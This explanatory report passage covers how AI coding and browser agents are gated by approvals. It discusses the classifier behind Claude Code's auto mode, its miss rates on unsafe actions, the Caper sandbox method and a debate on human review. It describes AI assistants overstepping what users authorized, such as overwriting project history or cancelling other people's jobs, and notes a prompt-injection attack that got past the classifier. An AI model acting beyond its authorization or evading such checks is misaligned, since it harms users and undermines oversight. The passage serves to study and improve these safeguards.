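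The rule for sensitive sites is predictable because it uses a list. Chrome relies partly on a model's judgment to recognise other consequential actions, so the assistant may sometimes fail to ask. For Dana's grocery order, Chrome should ask at checkout, when she can see the total. It might not ask when the assistant fills in the delivery notes, where her appointments could leak. In that case, it would rely on the User Alignment Critic.

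### Approval by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode sends most approval requests to a model instead of the user. It became the default for several groups of customers in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

Auto mode lets the assistant read files and edit those in its project folder without a check. A second model, the classifier, checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block, then reasons more carefully about anything it would block. It receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's explanations or the text the assistant has retrieved, so neither the assistant's arguments nor text from a hostile web page can influence it directly. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session,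 the software prompts the user for approval.

Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and allowed 17% of real cases in which the assistant had overreached. The second figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks the assistant to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

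Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. For instance, a user might ask the assistant to cancel an old job when other people's jobs had similar names. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it examined. Auto mode let through 81.0% of all unsafe actions, including file edits, which the classifier never examined.

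| Test of auto mode | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, invented data thefts | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier examined | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Ji and colleagues caution that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests near the limit of what the user had authorized. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since then. In tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on invented attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, which is reasonable given Rehberger's successful attack on the same mode.

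Both people and classifiers usually judge a command by its text, which may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. Another model compares the effects with the user's request, and Caper then keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. On one benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8–21.2% with six existing systems. When the researchers hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool, the rate was 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the other systems.

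This method suits changes that software can undo. Trying out a change to Dana's calendar could show that it would cancel a meeting, but the software couldn't take back an email sent to the supplier as a test.

Fatigue doesn't affect a classifier, and by Anthropic's figures it catches far more than a developer who has already answered 50 prompts. But Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may be worse than careful manual review, and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems. A classifier's approval is also only a prediction that the user would agree. The classifier can reasonably be used to decide whether an action falls within what Dana has authorized, but it can't authorize anything more.

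### Whether a person should always be involved

Two US officials disagreed about constant human review at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wanted the tools to do the work and report back, under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

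Phogat's position lets someone stop a mistake before it affects anyone and makes that person accountable for the decision, which matters at an agency that handles law-enforcement information. The evidence on fatigue supports Rojas, since a person who approves hundreds of steps may catch very few mistakes while making everyone think the work is under control. The two views are compatible if keeping a human in the loop means that a person makes the consequential decisions rather than approving every tool call.

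Rojas also said, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," because he considered today's models too immature without strong safeguards. This makes his case for less review more convincing, since nobody has to watch for requests to delete records if the assistant can't delete them. An agency that reduced review but let assistants keep their users' full access would lose a protection without replacing it.

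### Where approval works and where it doesn't

Approval works best for occasional actions whose important details fit on the screen, such as paying a named company, cancelling one meeting or deleting a short list of files. Dana can approve her reply to the supplier because it is two lines long and she knows what she wants to tell him.

Asking for approval works badly when the user can't see the harm. She may approve a script without knowing what it does, or an email with a confidential figure encoded in a harmless-looking detail. Permission to read a whole mailbox is also hard to judge, because the danger depends on what the assistant later does with the contents. In these cases, narrowing the assistant's access helps more than asking for another approval.

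Some limits should hold even if the user approves the action. Dana's assistant should never be able to send the salary folder outside the company, because she has no right to release it. It also shouldn't be able to expand its own permissions, approve its own requests or turn off the log. Anthropic's classifier has "hard deny" rules for actions such as sending secrets outside, and companies can add more. But a user can get around these rules by leaving auto mode, so a company also needs limits in the file and mail services that only an authorized administrator can change.

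The company can't rely on users to set these limits themselves. In Yan's experiment, participants set only 16 of their 140 rules to "never". For private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They then approved about 70% of the requests to read their bank transactions and private messages, although none of the day's tasks required either.
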